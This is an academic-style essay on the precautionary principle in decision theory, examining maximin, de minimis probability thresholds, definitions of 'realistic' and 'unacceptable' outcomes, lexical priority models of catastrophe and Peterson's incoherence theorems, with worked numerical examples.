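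Gardiner argued that he had found the core of the principle because his version matches people's intuitions about central cases. One of his everyday examples was buying insurance. A household pays a premium it will hardly miss to avoid a loss that would ruin it. The example supports his conditions about gains and losses better than his condition about probabilities, because insurers often know quite accurately how many houses burn down each year, and a family that learned the figure would still have good reason to insure.

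In *There is no core to precaution*, Thalos (2009) argues that no single decision rule could capture these intuitions. A collection of practices from navigation does better, according to Thalos, because precaution consists of many things that are appropriate at different stages, from meeting a problem to resolving it. A captain who runs into fog, for instance, might slow down, post a lookout and wait for the radar to be repaired before deciding whether to enter a harbour. Most of this is preparation for the choice that Gardiner's principle addresses.

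Gardiner claimed only to have captured some core cases, so he could welcome the other practices and still say that the captain must eventually decide about the harbour. But Thalos's point does expose a weakness in how people use the principle. If they compare only a ban with unrestricted use, they may not think of a third option they could include, such as a small trial to find out how dangerous the technology is.

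Bognar (2011), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?*, argues that the precautionary approach can instead be based on a principle drawn from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. If prioritarians measure the importance of well-being by its square root, for example, raising someone's well-being from 1 to 2 counts about eight times as much as raising it from 100 to 101. Such a view gives extra weight to the victims of a disaster but still counts what everyone else would lose by preventing it, so it avoids Clarke's complaint about gains.

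Gardiner's best reply is that prioritarianism is about how much different people's gains and losses matter, whereas he was addressing the problem that nobody knows which gains and losses will occur. A prioritarian would ordinarily compare two climate policies by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability. Bognar's approach may well be better than maximin when rough probabilities are available, but without them a prioritarian needs another rule for choosing under uncertainty, and could adopt Gardiner's.

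## Can "realistic" be defined without a probability?

Gardiner applies maximin only to realistic outcomes, and only where nobody has reliable probabilities. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, sees a tension between these requirements. It seems that people can call an outcome realistic only if they have some evidence of how likely it is, and that they could then express this evidence as a probability, at least roughly.

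An example in Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) shows why Gardiner needs the word "realistic". A stranger demands a man's wallet and threatens, if he refuses, to order a nuclear strike that will kill billions of people. The man doesn't believe the threat, but he can't rule it out. If he includes the strike in his decision table as an outcome that only refusing could cause, maximin requires him to hand over the wallet. Expected utility may require the same, because a one in a billion chance of several billion deaths amounts to several expected deaths. A good definition of "realistic" would exclude the stranger's strike and include a danger such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

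Hopster thinks the outcomes in Gardiner's cases have probabilities, though unclear ones. Drawing on the philosopher Dominic Roser, he notes that people can base a probability on almost any evidence, including the track record of long-range forecasts and even the tone in which scientists talk about climate change. Scientists might say there is a 1% to 18% chance that the ice sheet is already unstable, and add how confident they are in that range. Hopster calls an outcome a "real possibility" if such evidence puts its probability above some minimum, which he allows may be vague. Judging an outcome to be a real possibility in this sense is therefore a likelihood judgment of the third grade, that a probability exceeds some level.

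Even if people could turn their evidence into a probability, that doesn't mean they must do so before they call an outcome realistic. A doctor can recognise measles from a rash without calculating anything, although a statistician could work out a probability from it. Whether "realistic" presupposes a likelihood judgment therefore depends on which test people use to decide that an outcome is realistic.

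### De minimis thresholds

The simplest test is a de minimis threshold, a probability below which people ignore a possible harm. The name comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex* (the court does not concern itself with trifles). Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, recount that the US Food and Drug Administration introduced the idea in the 1980s. Many substances can in principle cause cancer, but some are extremely unlikely to in the quantities people use. One estimate put the lifetime risk from certain food additives at one in 19 billion.

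Nobody has found a good way to choose the threshold below which a risk can be ignored. Some writers have suggested one in 10,000 and others one in a million. As Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) recount in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Martin Peterson asked in 2002 why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of one in a million but not one slightly higher. He also rejected a proposal to ignore any man-made risk no greater than the natural level of the same risk, since some natural risks, such as radon gas, are worth worrying about.

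Another proposal was to ignore harms that nobody could detect afterwards. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson had imagined substances that each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point. If the chance starts near zero, investigators can identify individual victims. If it starts at 10%, they can't distinguish the extra deaths from random variation, although the substance kills just as many people. Peterson settled on a threshold with a vague boundary, and added that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible.

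People can count the collapse of the ice sheet under such a rule only if they judge that its probability is above the threshold, which they can't do under pure Knightian uncertainty. A regulator could reverse the burden of proof and count every outcome except those whose probability is known to be below the threshold. People would then need to judge only that the collapse is possible in order to count it, but they could not exclude the stranger's nuclear strike without judging that its probability is very low.

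### Mechanisms, consistency and evidence

Shue's test asks, without using a number, whether scientists understand a danger's mechanism and see the conditions for it developing. In *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, he calls this "threshold likelihood" and intends it to replace a probability when nobody can calculate one. The test gives the right answer in both examples. Glaciologists understand how warm seawater melts the ice sheet from below, and they can measure the warming. The man with the wallet knows of no way the stranger could launch a missile.

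To apply Shue's test, people need to know what could cause the disaster. They may also need to make a comparison, since a disaster is usually likelier once its conditions are building up than before. They do not need to judge that its probability is above any particular level. Shue also describes the likelihood of a danger that passes his test as "significant", but this does not follow. In the lottery with ten million tickets, everyone understands how a ticket wins, and by the night of the draw all the conditions are in place, but no ticket is at all likely to win. People who apply the test without judging levels of probability therefore can't conclude that every danger that passes it is reasonably likely.

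The test can also exclude too much. Manufacturers began putting chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators around 1930, but nobody knew of a mechanism by which these gases could damage the ozone layer until chemists described one in the 1970s. Anyone applying Shue's test before then would have found no threat. Shue claims only that his conditions are sufficient to require action, so he can accept that other dangers deserve attention too. But Gardiner also needs a way to decide which outcomes to leave out.

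Gregor Betz, a philosopher of science, proposed in 2010 distinguishing possibilities that scientists have shown to be consistent with what they know from those that nobody has refuted. Scientists can show that a sea-level rise of several metres is possible, for example, by pointing out that seas stood that much higher in an earlier warm period. If someone suggests that a new chemical might make all fish infertile, biologists may be unable to refute this or to show that it fits everything they know. Betz's distinction requires only judgments of the first grade, that something is possible, because a scenario can be consistent with our knowledge and still be extremely improbable.

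This makes it hard to use the distinction to define "realistic". If every possibility that nobody has refuted counts as realistic, so does Manson's story about emissions cuts leading to dictatorship. If only possibilities shown to be consistent count, the stranger's nuclear strike may still qualify, since some people have the authority to order one and, for all the man knows, the stranger is one of them. The stricter test may also be too demanding for complicated dangers. Scientists can't easily use a climate model to show that an outcome is consistent with everything they know, because every model contains simplifying assumptions that they know to be false.

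Regulators more often ask whether there is scientific evidence of a threat. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes strong versions of the principle as requiring precaution against any serious hazard that is "scientifically plausible". In his own account, the amount of knowledge required can vary. One version might ban an activity if it could possibly cause irreversible harm. Another might require people to find a substitute, where feasible, if there is some scientific evidence that the activity will cause such harm.

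On a common view, evidence for a claim is anything that makes it more likely. A study in which a chemical gives rats tumours makes human cancers seem more likely, but they may still be very improbable. So "some scientific evidence" requires at most a comparison of likelihoods, which is a judgment of the second grade. "Plausible" usually means more than this, and anyone who takes it to mean "not too improbable" has reintroduced a threshold. Steel adds that no fixed standard of evidence would remove Manson's contradiction, because the harms of a precaution might also meet the standard.

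Carter and Peterson point out that if the standard of evidence is lower when the possible harm is worse, which seems sensible, somebody must decide how bad the harm would be. In 2012 builders in Texas had to halt a $15 million highway project for several weeks after someone found a spider on the site that was believed extinct. Environmentalists and builders disagreed profoundly about how much the spider's extinction would matter. If the most worried person's view sets the standard, almost any harm will count as severe. If regulators average everyone's views, developers will always play down the damage and environmental agencies will always stress it, so the average may hardly reflect how bad the damage would be.

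Hopster partly avoids this difficulty by requiring every threat to meet a minimum standard of evidence before its severity matters. For example, he sees no credible scientific basis for the fear that 5G phone networks will ruin people's health, so the severity of that harm is irrelevant. This rule also handles the stranger well, who could otherwise always make his threat count by adding more victims. To judge whether a threat meets the minimum, Hopster would consider whether scientists understand the mechanism, whether independent lines of evidence agree and whether there are historical precedents. He concedes that in practice people may do as well or better without expressing any of this as a probability.

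### When the evidence for a probability is poor

Anyone who uses a probability threshold must decide how to treat estimates they don't trust. Carter and Peterson imagine someone who estimates that a substance has a one in a billion chance of causing cancer, but thinks there is only a 1% chance that this estimate is correct. Multiplying these gives one in 100 billion, so the less the person trusts the estimate, the safer the substance appears, which is the wrong result. The person could instead multiply the 1% by the probability that the substance is safe, so that doubt would make it look less safe, but Carter and Peterson see no principled reason to prefer this calculation.

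Keeping a risk's probability separate from the confidence in that estimate causes a different problem. Suppose regulators ignore a risk only if they are at least 95% confident that its probability is below one in a million. They may ignore a risk if they are 95% confident that it is just under one in a million, but not if they are 94.9% confident that it is below one in a trillion, so a drop of 0.1 percentage points in confidence outweighs a roughly millionfold reduction in the estimated risk. The regulators might also wonder how confident they should be in that confidence, and so on without end.

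Hopster answers that people should multiply after all, but only for a fixed outcome that they already regard as the worst realistic case. Suppose the direct evidence suggests that the North Sea will rise by at most one metre this century. Doubts about that evidence might be a reason to prepare for a rise of up to two metres. But once people have settled on two metres as the worst realistic case, weaker evidence for that rise should make them take it less seriously. In his view, Carter and Peterson reached the opposite conclusion because they let the outcome get worse as the evidence became less certain.

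This reply works well for weak evidence that a harm will happen, but Carter and Peterson's example concerns weak evidence that a harm is improbable. Their example already specifies the harm, which is cancer. Doubt matters because the cancer might be more probable than the estimate suggests. Hopster also assumes that people have already identified the worst realistic case, which is what the threshold was supposed to help them do.

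The multiplication goes wrong because it leaves out what happens if the estimate is mistaken:

overall probability = (chance the estimate is right × the estimate) + (chance it is wrong × probability of harm if it is wrong)

Suppose the regulators would put the chance of cancer at one in 1,000 if the estimate is wrong. The overall probability is then (0.01 × 0.000000001) + (0.99 × 0.001), or about one in 1,000. Their doubt makes the substance look about a million times more dangerous. Doubt can also make a danger look smaller. If a model gives an 18% chance that the ice sheet will collapse, but scientists think the model is as likely to be wrong as right and would put the chance at 2% if it is wrong, the overall probability is 10%.

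So doubt moves the figure towards whatever people would believe if the estimate were wrong. That solves the puzzle for anyone who can supply all the numbers. Under Knightian uncertainty nobody can, so a probability threshold can't help decide what is realistic.

### One catastrophe or a hundred

Whether a danger passes a threshold can also depend on how people describe it. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1% chance of a catastrophic leak, and its owners ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.1%. They have to consider the leak. But if their engineers list a hundred separate ways it could happen, each with a 0.01% chance, every scenario falls below the threshold and the owners can ignore them all, even though the plant is just as dangerous as before.

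Smith gives the example of a homeowner who wants to drill into a wall. One in 10,000 houses like this one has asbestos in the walls, and half of these contain blue asbestos and half brown, which are equally harmful. If the homeowner ignores possibilities less likely than one in 15,000, they must consider asbestos in general but can ignore each colour. Describing outcomes in as much detail as possible doesn't help, because drilling could release millions of slightly different mixtures of plaster, wood and concrete, each so improbable that the homeowner would have to ignore every possible outcome.

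A fairly natural way for people who use maximin to avoid this is to apply the threshold to the chance of any outcome at or above some level of harm, such as a leak that kills at least a thousand people. If every scenario on the engineers' list is that bad, the chance is at least 1% however they divide the scenarios. But this chance is harder to judge than that of a single scenario, because it covers every way such a disaster could happen, including ways nobody has thought of.

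Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal enough, meaning they would need a special explanation. If a bus journey that normally takes 20 minutes takes an hour, there must be an explanation, such as a breakdown or roadworks. But if an opponent at poker is dealt an unusually good hand, it may just be luck. Smith ranks outcomes by how much explanation they need, starting from 0 for the most normal. If finding blue asbestos has rank 2 and finding brown asbestos has rank 3, finding either has rank 2, the lower of the two. So people can't divide a danger into parts that are all more abnormal than the whole.

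Judging how abnormal something is does not require any of the stronger grades of likelihood judgment. A particular lottery ticket is very improbable to win, but its win would need no special explanation. Smith's test also captures much of what people seem to mean by "realistic". For instance, if someone with the authority to order a nuclear strike were robbing people in the street, that would take a lot of explaining.

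However, an abnormal outcome can be likely. Smith describes a damaged roof that will fall if any one of its 20 supports fails. If each support independently has a 5% chance of failing, the roof has about a 64% chance of falling. But if each support's failure is abnormal enough to ignore, so is the roof's collapse. In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) object that the most abnormal dangers, such as extremely high levels of radon, are sometimes the most severe, and that a disease can have an abnormal cause and still be common. Smith has since replied in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* and outlined ways to modify the theory.

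### Should anyone ignore small risks?

Lundgren and Stefánsson had already argued that de minimis thresholds have no place in a theory of rational choice. They question even Peterson's threshold of one in a trillion. If everyone faced that risk of death, the expected number of deaths would be 0.008 in a world of eight billion people, but 100 million in a world of 100 billion billion. So a sensible threshold has to depend on how many people bear the risk.

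But people can divide a population, just as they can divide an outcome. Suppose each of a thousand towns has 10,000 residents and is considering a chemical that gives every resident a one in a million chance of dying. The expected number of deaths in each town is 0.01, so each town might reasonably ignore the risk. Across all the towns, the expected number is ten, and at least one death is almost certain. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that regulators would have to apply the threshold to the whole population over time, taking account of other chemicals introduced later. Nobody can do that, and a threshold was attractive partly because it would make decisions easier.

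They also object to ignoring small risks completely. A town must choose between two playground paints that are identical except that one could cause cancer in children with an extremely rare condition. If the risk is below the threshold, an official who ignores it must rank the paints equally. Yet the safer paint is never worse, and it is better if a child with the condition comes to play. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, continued the argument with Aven and Seif, who had defended de minimis thresholds as useful in practice.

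Many people who maximise expected utility could accept these criticisms and stop using thresholds, since a very low probability usually gives an outcome very little weight. People who follow maximin can't, because every outcome they enter in the table counts fully, however improbable it is. Gardiner could deal with the paint example by letting unrealistic outcomes break ties, but he has no such easy answer for the towns example. If each town regards a death from the chemical as unrealistic, all of them may accept the chemical for a small benefit, and several people will probably die.

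### Degrees of membership

The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski object to sorting outcomes into those that count and those that don't. They had earlier written that a sensible decision-maker should consider a "credible" or "realistic" list of states, but then admitted that these words were too vague to use. Manski had found that the Oxford English Dictionary defines "credible" as "believable" and vice versa.

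In November 2026, Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, proposed giving each state a number from 0 to 1 for how fully it belongs on the list. The idea comes from fuzzy set theory, in which something can belong to a set to some degree. A state with a membership of 0 is impossible, and one with a higher membership should have more influence on the choice. They suggest three requirements for any rule that uses these numbers:

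- If one option is at least as good as another in every state with positive membership, and better in some, the rule must rank it at least as high.
- Outcomes in states with zero membership must not affect the choice.
- If the rule selects an option that would be best in a certain state, raising that state's membership must not make it switch to an option that would be worse there.

Maximin has an obvious extension, which is to multiply each payoff by the membership of its state and then select the option whose lowest result is highest. Dominitz and Manski find that this rule respects their requirement about better options but often violates one of the others. As an example, suppose a farmer is choosing between two crops:

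| | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Crop A | 20 | 3 |
| Crop B | 10 | 8 |

A dry year has a membership of 1. If a wet year has a membership of 0.1, crop A's weighted payoffs are 2 in a wet year and 3 in a dry year, and crop B's are 1 and 8. The rule selects A because its lowest weighted payoff is 2 and B's is 1. If the farmer then raises the membership of a wet year to 0.35, the weighted payoffs become 7 and 3 for A and 3.5 and 8 for B, and the rule selects B. The farmer has switched to the crop that does worse in a wet year because they took a wet year more seriously. If a wet year has zero membership, both crops have a lowest weighted payoff of 0, so the rule ranks them equally even though B is better in a dry year.

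This happens because multiplying a gain by a small number makes it look like a bad outcome, so the worst cases can come from the least credible states. If every payoff is a loss, the rule meets all three requirements. Dominitz and Manski give an example in which losses supposedly lead to a violation, but its inequalities contradict one another. But restating the farmer's payoffs as losses doesn't fully fix the rule. If we subtract 21 from each payoff, the rule selects B at both levels of membership, so the choice at 0.1 depends on where the farmer puts zero on the scale.

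Dominitz and Manski prefer two other rules that always meet their requirements. One adds up each option's weighted payoffs. The other uses regret, the amount by which an option falls short of the best available in a given state, and selects the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. The farmer's regret is 10 for choosing B in a wet year and 5 for choosing A in a dry year, so the regret rule selects B when the membership of a wet year is below 0.5 and A when it is above. Unlike weighted maximin, it moves towards the wet-year crop as a wet year becomes more credible.

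They give two reasons for denying that membership is probability. First, probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of one state means lowering that of another, but the farmer can raise the membership of a wet year and leave that of a dry year at 1. Second, a probability describes how likely a state is, given that the true state is on the list, whereas membership concerns which states should be on the list. They also allow some membership for "none of the above", a state nobody has described.

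The difference is less clear when the farmer uses memberships to make a choice. Adding up payoffs weighted by memberships of 0.1 and 1 leads to the same choice as maximising expected utility with the chance of a wet year set at 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Dominitz and Manski accept this equivalence. The regret rule doesn't reduce to expected utility in the same way, but the farmer still has to decide whether the membership of a wet year is above or below 0.5. Someone with no idea how likely a wet year is may be unable to decide that either. Dominitz and Manski plan to study whether people can form such judgments and find them useful.

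### One in a trillion

The best evidence that "realistic" contains a hidden probability threshold may be that people would withdraw the word if they learned that an outcome was improbable enough. If a minister called the failure of a dam realistic, and engineers then established that its probability was one in a trillion, the minister would surely withdraw the word. This suggests that the minister had assumed a higher probability, which is a likelihood judgment of the third grade. If everyone who calls an outcome realistic makes such an assumption, nobody can apply Gardiner's principle under pure Knightian uncertainty.

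Smith offers a case that makes the argument less obvious. Someone puts one bullet in one of a vast number of revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points the gun at an innocent person and pulls the trigger. Smith thinks that nobody may ignore the possibility of killing the person, however many revolvers there are. Perhaps even an outcome with a probability of one in a trillion can deserve attention. But people may object mainly because it is wrong to treat anyone that way, and they could still say that the person's death was not a realistic prospect.

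A better reply is that the minister would withdraw the word, but that this wouldn't reveal an earlier assumption. Suppose a woman sees her neighbour Tom at the station and later learns that his identical twin was there that morning. She withdraws her claim to have seen Tom, but she hadn't first judged that he probably had no twin. She relied on what she saw, and the new information showed that this was not enough. Philosophers call such information a *defeater*. The minister may similarly have called the failure realistic because engineers had found a crack and understood how it could spread. Learning that the probability was tiny would defeat that claim, even if the minister had never considered the probability.

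This reply fits the exception Shue makes for compelling evidence that a danger is improbable. The stranger's nuclear strike remains excluded, because the man with the wallet had no good reason to take it seriously to begin with.

The woman's claim rules out that the person she saw was Tom's twin, even if she never considered that possibility. If "realistic" similarly rules out a probability of one in a trillion or less, the minister should be willing to conclude that the dam's chance of failing is higher than that. But the minister would draw this conclusion from the evidence about the crack and would not need it to call the failure realistic. The conclusion would also be of little use in an expected-utility calculation. In the rough climate example, the break-even probability was 4%, and knowing that the chance of catastrophe is above one in a trillion does not show whether it is above 4%.

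The argument would matter more if people stopped calling an outcome realistic at a much higher probability. Someone might say that rain is not a realistic worry for a picnic if its chance is one in 1,000, but few people would say this about the failure of a dam above a city. If the minister would call the dam's failure unrealistic only at one in a million, the hidden threshold is much lower than for rain. People would then be judging what is realistic partly by how bad it would be, so no single probability could define the word.

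## Does calling an outcome unacceptable depend on how likely it is?

People use the word "unacceptable" in two ways. Someone may call a nuclear war unacceptable because of what it would do to people. People can often tell how bad something would be without knowing whether it will happen, so on this use Rawls's third condition looks easier to apply than the requirement that outcomes be realistic. But a patient may call an operation unacceptable because it kills one patient in five, and agree to another that kills one in 100,000. Death is the worst outcome of both operations, so this patient is objecting to the size of the chance.

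On the first reading, an outcome is unacceptable because of its severity alone, so a chooser can apply Rawls's condition by judging only that the outcome is possible. Rawls seems to have meant this, since he wrote about outcomes that one can hardly accept and declined to ask how likely the principle of average utility was to lead to slavery. On the second reading, an option is unacceptable because its chance of such an outcome is too high, which implies a probability threshold even if the patient could not say exactly where it lies.

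### Driving to the pharmacy

The severity reading forbids too much if people must reject every option that might lead to an unacceptable outcome. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, considers someone who could drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. Suppose the drive has a one in 100 million chance of killing somebody. If a death is unacceptable, this rule forbids the drive, and the friend has to put up with the headache. The rule would also forbid flying.

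Rawls's second condition arguably holds for the driver, because curing a headache is a small gain compared with a life. But the first condition fails, because accident statistics provide a reliable probability of a fatal crash, so maximin does not apply and the driver may go. A person offered a lift in a new kind of vehicle with no safety record would need a different reason to accept, such as that a fatal crash is unrealistic.

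Some writers accept the severity reading for the gravest harms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Simon Caney's argument that climate change threatens human rights, while strict emissions cuts by the rich would not. On the encyclopedia's interpretation, people must treat a plausible violation of rights as if it were certain, provided they can avoid it without risking other violations. Harsanyi accused maximin choosers of doing this. Caney also points out that the rich would enjoy most of the benefits of continued emissions and the poor would bear most of the danger. That is a good reason to find a risk unacceptable, and it doesn't depend on how likely the harm is. But drivers also impose risks on pedestrians, and few people conclude that driving is unacceptable.

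The second reading allows ordinary driving, but it fits badly with Rawls's first condition. Under pure Knightian uncertainty, nobody can judge that the chance of disaster is above any given level, so nobody can establish that it is too great. People who have a rough range for the chance may be able to. The family considering a house below a dam might say that even the engineers' lowest estimate, a 1% chance that the dam fails, is too much. But if they mean that the house is not cheap enough to justify a 1% chance, they have already compared the risk with the gain, and maximizing expected utility would lead to the same choice.

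### Infinitely bad outcomes

One could defend the severity reading by noting that the break-even probability, g/(g + L), falls as the loss grows. If the loss is infinite, no chance above zero is small enough to accept.

Smith shows why this does not work. A doctor has three drugs, each of which would cure an otherwise fatal disease. The drugs have a 20%, a 1% and a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient, so the doctor should obviously give the third. But if death counts as an infinite loss, multiplying it by any of these probabilities still gives an infinite loss. All three drugs then have an expected utility of minus infinity, and so does leaving the patient to die. Maximin doesn't rank the options either, because death is the worst outcome of each.

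Environmentalists face a similar problem if they give nature infinite value, because saving a large forest then seems no better than saving a small one. In 2017 the philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed making infinite value relative. A forest could be infinitely valuable compared with money, for example, but only twice as valuable as a forest half its size.

They later proposed a simpler model that gives catastrophe *lexical priority*, meaning that no amount of ordinary benefit can outweigh it. As Stefánsson (2024) explains in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, each outcome gets two scores. The first is −1 if the outcome is a catastrophe and 0 if it isn't, and the second measures ordinary costs and benefits. The chooser compares the options' expected first scores, and looks at the second scores only if those are equal.

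Since the first score is always −1 or 0, its expected value is minus the probability of catastrophe. The doctor's drugs score −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the third ranks highest. The rule therefore minimises the chance of catastrophe and uses ordinary benefits to break ties. The doctor doesn't need the actual figures, only to know which drug is least likely to kill the patient. That comparison is a likelihood judgment of the second grade, so the attempt to judge by severity alone still depends on likelihood.

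The lexical rule still forbids the drive to the pharmacy if staying at home endangers nobody, because a headache cannot outweigh even a one in 100 million chance of death. Stefánsson gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, which critics warned in 2008 might create a black hole and end humanity. Stefánsson thinks the physicists were right to switch it on but could not have been absolutely certain that the critics were wrong. If leaving it off carried no risk of extinction, the lexical rule would have required them to abandon it, however valuable the research. A defender could reply that the research might one day help people to survive some other danger. The decision would then depend on which of the two tiny chances was larger.

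Smith adds a de minimis threshold, below which risks are ignored. If the driver ignores any chance of death below one in 50 million, for instance, the headache can affect the decision again. But the driver must then judge whether the risk falls below the threshold. Smith prefers to sort risks by how abnormal they are, which would avoid that judgment.

Stefánsson also asks where catastrophe begins. Suppose a government considering a lockdown decides that 2,000 patients in intensive care would be a catastrophe and 1,999 would not. A large enough economic gain could then justify a risk of 1,999 patients, but no gain could justify even the slightest risk of 2,000. The government might say instead that the boundary is vague, and that one extra patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. It could then prefer a policy with 1,001 patients and more money to one with 1,000, a policy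 with 1,002 and still more money to that, and so on up to 3,000, which is clearly a catastrophe. But the lexical rule also requires it to prefer the first policy to the last, so its preferences form a cycle. If it tries to break the cycle by forbidding both of two borderline policies, it may have no permissible option left.

Bartha and DesRoches defend their model partly on practical grounds, arguing that it can be a reasonable way to decide when people must act but can't settle the probabilities and utilities precisely enough to calculate expected utility. Stefánsson agrees that the model may sometimes work better in practice than expected utility. This defence is most convincing when one option is clearly much more dangerous than the others and the gains from choosing it are modest.

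### Catastrophe on both sides

Often no option is free of danger. *Climate nudging, catastrophes, and cost benefit analysis* (DesRoches, Bartha and colleagues, 2026) discusses green nudges, which are attempts to steer people towards behaviour that is better for the environment, such as making renewable electricity the default and letting customers opt out. The article argues that ordinary cost–benefit analysis has difficulty with possible catastrophes, whether from nudging or from climate change, and considers the lexical rule as an alternative. If nudging and not nudging might both end in catastrophe, the rule recommends whichever is less likely to do so.

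To see what such a choice requires, suppose that acting leads to a loss L with probability p and otherwise to a gain g. Refraining leads to the same loss with probability q and otherwise changes nothing. Then:

expected utility of acting = (1 − p)g − pL

expected utility of refraining = −qL

Refraining is better when:

(p − q)L > (1 − p)g

The left-hand side is the extra expected loss from acting, and the right-hand side is the expected gain. If q is zero, this gives the earlier break-even probability. If q is above zero, knowing p is no longer enough. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 1,000, the results are:

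| Chance of catastrophe if you refrain (q) | Refraining is better if p is above | Required gap between p and q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0 percentage points |
| 2% | 3.0% | 1.0 percentage points |
| 20% | 20.8% | 0.8 percentage points |

A person who knows only that acting carries a 10% chance of catastrophe should refrain in the first two rows and act in the third. But someone who knows that acting makes catastrophe at least one percentage point more likely than refraining does can refrain without knowing either probability. As the loss grows relative to the gain, the gap in probability needed to justify refraining shrinks towards zero, and expected utility comes to agree with the lexical rule, which favours refraining whenever p is greater than q.

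Buchak models climate policy in much the same way. A precautionary policy makes drastic climate change less likely but still possible, while an industrious policy makes people better off if it doesn't happen. If a risk-avoidant person squares the probabilities, the figure in the second row falls from 3% to about 2.5%. That person accepts less extra danger for the same gain, but still has to know how much extra danger there is.

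Maximin favours neither acting nor refraining, because the worst outcome of each is −L. Two rules break the tie without judging likelihoods, and both favour acting. The version of maximin that compares next-worst outcomes does so because g is better than nothing, and the regret rule does so because the largest possible regret is L for acting and L + g for refraining. Neither rule is very attractive, since both would recommend acting even if it had a 90% chance of catastrophe and refraining had a one in a million chance. Someone who treats the two unknown chances as equal will also act, because acting then seems no more dangerous and offers the possibility of g. To justify refraining, a cautious person has to judge that acting is more dangerous.

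The tie also disappears if one catastrophe is slightly worse than the other, sometimes with perverse results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example of Sven Ove Hansson's about a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment is necessary, unnecessary or useless. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the outcomes are:

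| | Only treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin selects doing nothing, which Hansson regarded as the precautionary choice. It selects this even if the treatment is almost certainly what the lake needs, because a failed treatment would make matters a little worse. Expected utility favours treatment if the chance that only treatment will save the lake is above 5/12 (about 42%).

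Another way to break a tie between two catastrophes is to exclude one as unrealistic, as Gardiner does to answer Manson's objection. But a test of realism may not rank dangers by likelihood. The encyclopedia reports that the philosopher David Resnik allows that a plausible threat may be almost impossible. If someone counts a well-understood but extremely unlikely danger from acting, and leaves out a poorly understood but more likely danger from refraining, maximin will select refraining, the more dangerous option.

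Earlier, a chooser who followed maximin under Rawls's conditions could give up at most a trivial gain by being too cautious. But if refraining is also dangerous, and turns out to be far more likely to cause the catastrophe, the loss from the chooser's mistake is a large part of L. The economist Alan Randall, whose view the encyclopedia also reports, accepts that precautions should not leave people facing a greater threat overall, and argues that the dangers of action and inaction are seldom equally balanced. He may well be right, but somebody still has to compare those dangers in each case.

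*Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (Steel and Bartha 2023) extends the lexical rule to choices that involve several catastrophes. According to Stefánsson, this version minimises the expected number of catastrophes when they are equally bad and more than one can happen. Suppose one plan has a 10% chance of leading to two catastrophes, and another has a 15% chance of leading to one. The expected numbers are 0.2 and 0.15, so the rule selects the second plan, although it is more likely to end in catastrophe. To apply the rule here, a chooser must know whether the second plan is more than twice as likely to go wrong as the first, not just that it is more likely to.

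### Peterson's two contradictions

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that no version of the precautionary principle can reasonably guide decisions that might have fatal outcomes, and proved two theorems to support this. That would include a version that simply tells people to prefer the option with the lower chance of catastrophe.

His first theorem concerns a principle with two parts. If one option is likelier to cause a catastrophe, people should prefer the other. If the options are equally likely to cause one, people should regard them as equally good. Suppose a government must choose between two sites for a chemical plant, and a west wind is more common than an east wind:

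| | No leak | Leak in a west wind | Leak in an east wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site X | no deaths | 1,000 deaths | 10,000 deaths |
| Site Y | no deaths | 10,000 deaths | 1,000 deaths |

1. Any leak is catastrophic at either site, so catastrophe is equally likely at both. By the second part of the principle, the sites are equally good.
2. A leak at Y is more likely to kill 10,000 people than 1,000. Swapping those two outcomes turns Y into X and makes the worse one less likely.
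3. Peterson assumes that making a worse outcome less likely, with everything else equal, makes an option better. So X is better than Y, which contradicts the first step.

A defender of precaution can easily avoid this problem by dropping the second part of the principle. If two options are equally likely to cause a catastrophe, people can still consider how many would die under each. The lexical rule allows this because its second score can distinguish one catastrophe from another.

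The second theorem is harder to avoid. It uses a weaker principle, which applies only when the catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely and one option is "sufficiently" more likely to cause one. Peterson combines this with a condition about trade-offs. He assumes that a better chance of good outcomes can sometimes make up for a greater chance of catastrophe. Consider two options whose possible outcomes are worth 200, 0 and −1,000:

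| | Excellent (200) | Ordinary (0) | Catastrophe (−1,000) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 10% | 88% | 2% | 0 |
| Option Y | 30% | 65% | 5% | 10 |

If a difference of three percentage points makes Y sufficiently more likely to cause the catastrophe, the precautionary principle rejects Y. Someone who accepts trade-offs may still choose Y for its greater chance of an excellent outcome, but they cannot then also accept the principle. Peterson's proof also assumed that people can rank all their options, and that an option is not a worse choice than another if its outcome is never worse.

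In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) thinks the contradiction is unsurprising. People who appeal to precaution often believe that ordinary benefits can't compensate for a catastrophe, so they never accepted the condition about trade-offs. Boyer-Kassem adds that many outcomes, such as deaths and economic gains, may have no common measure of value.

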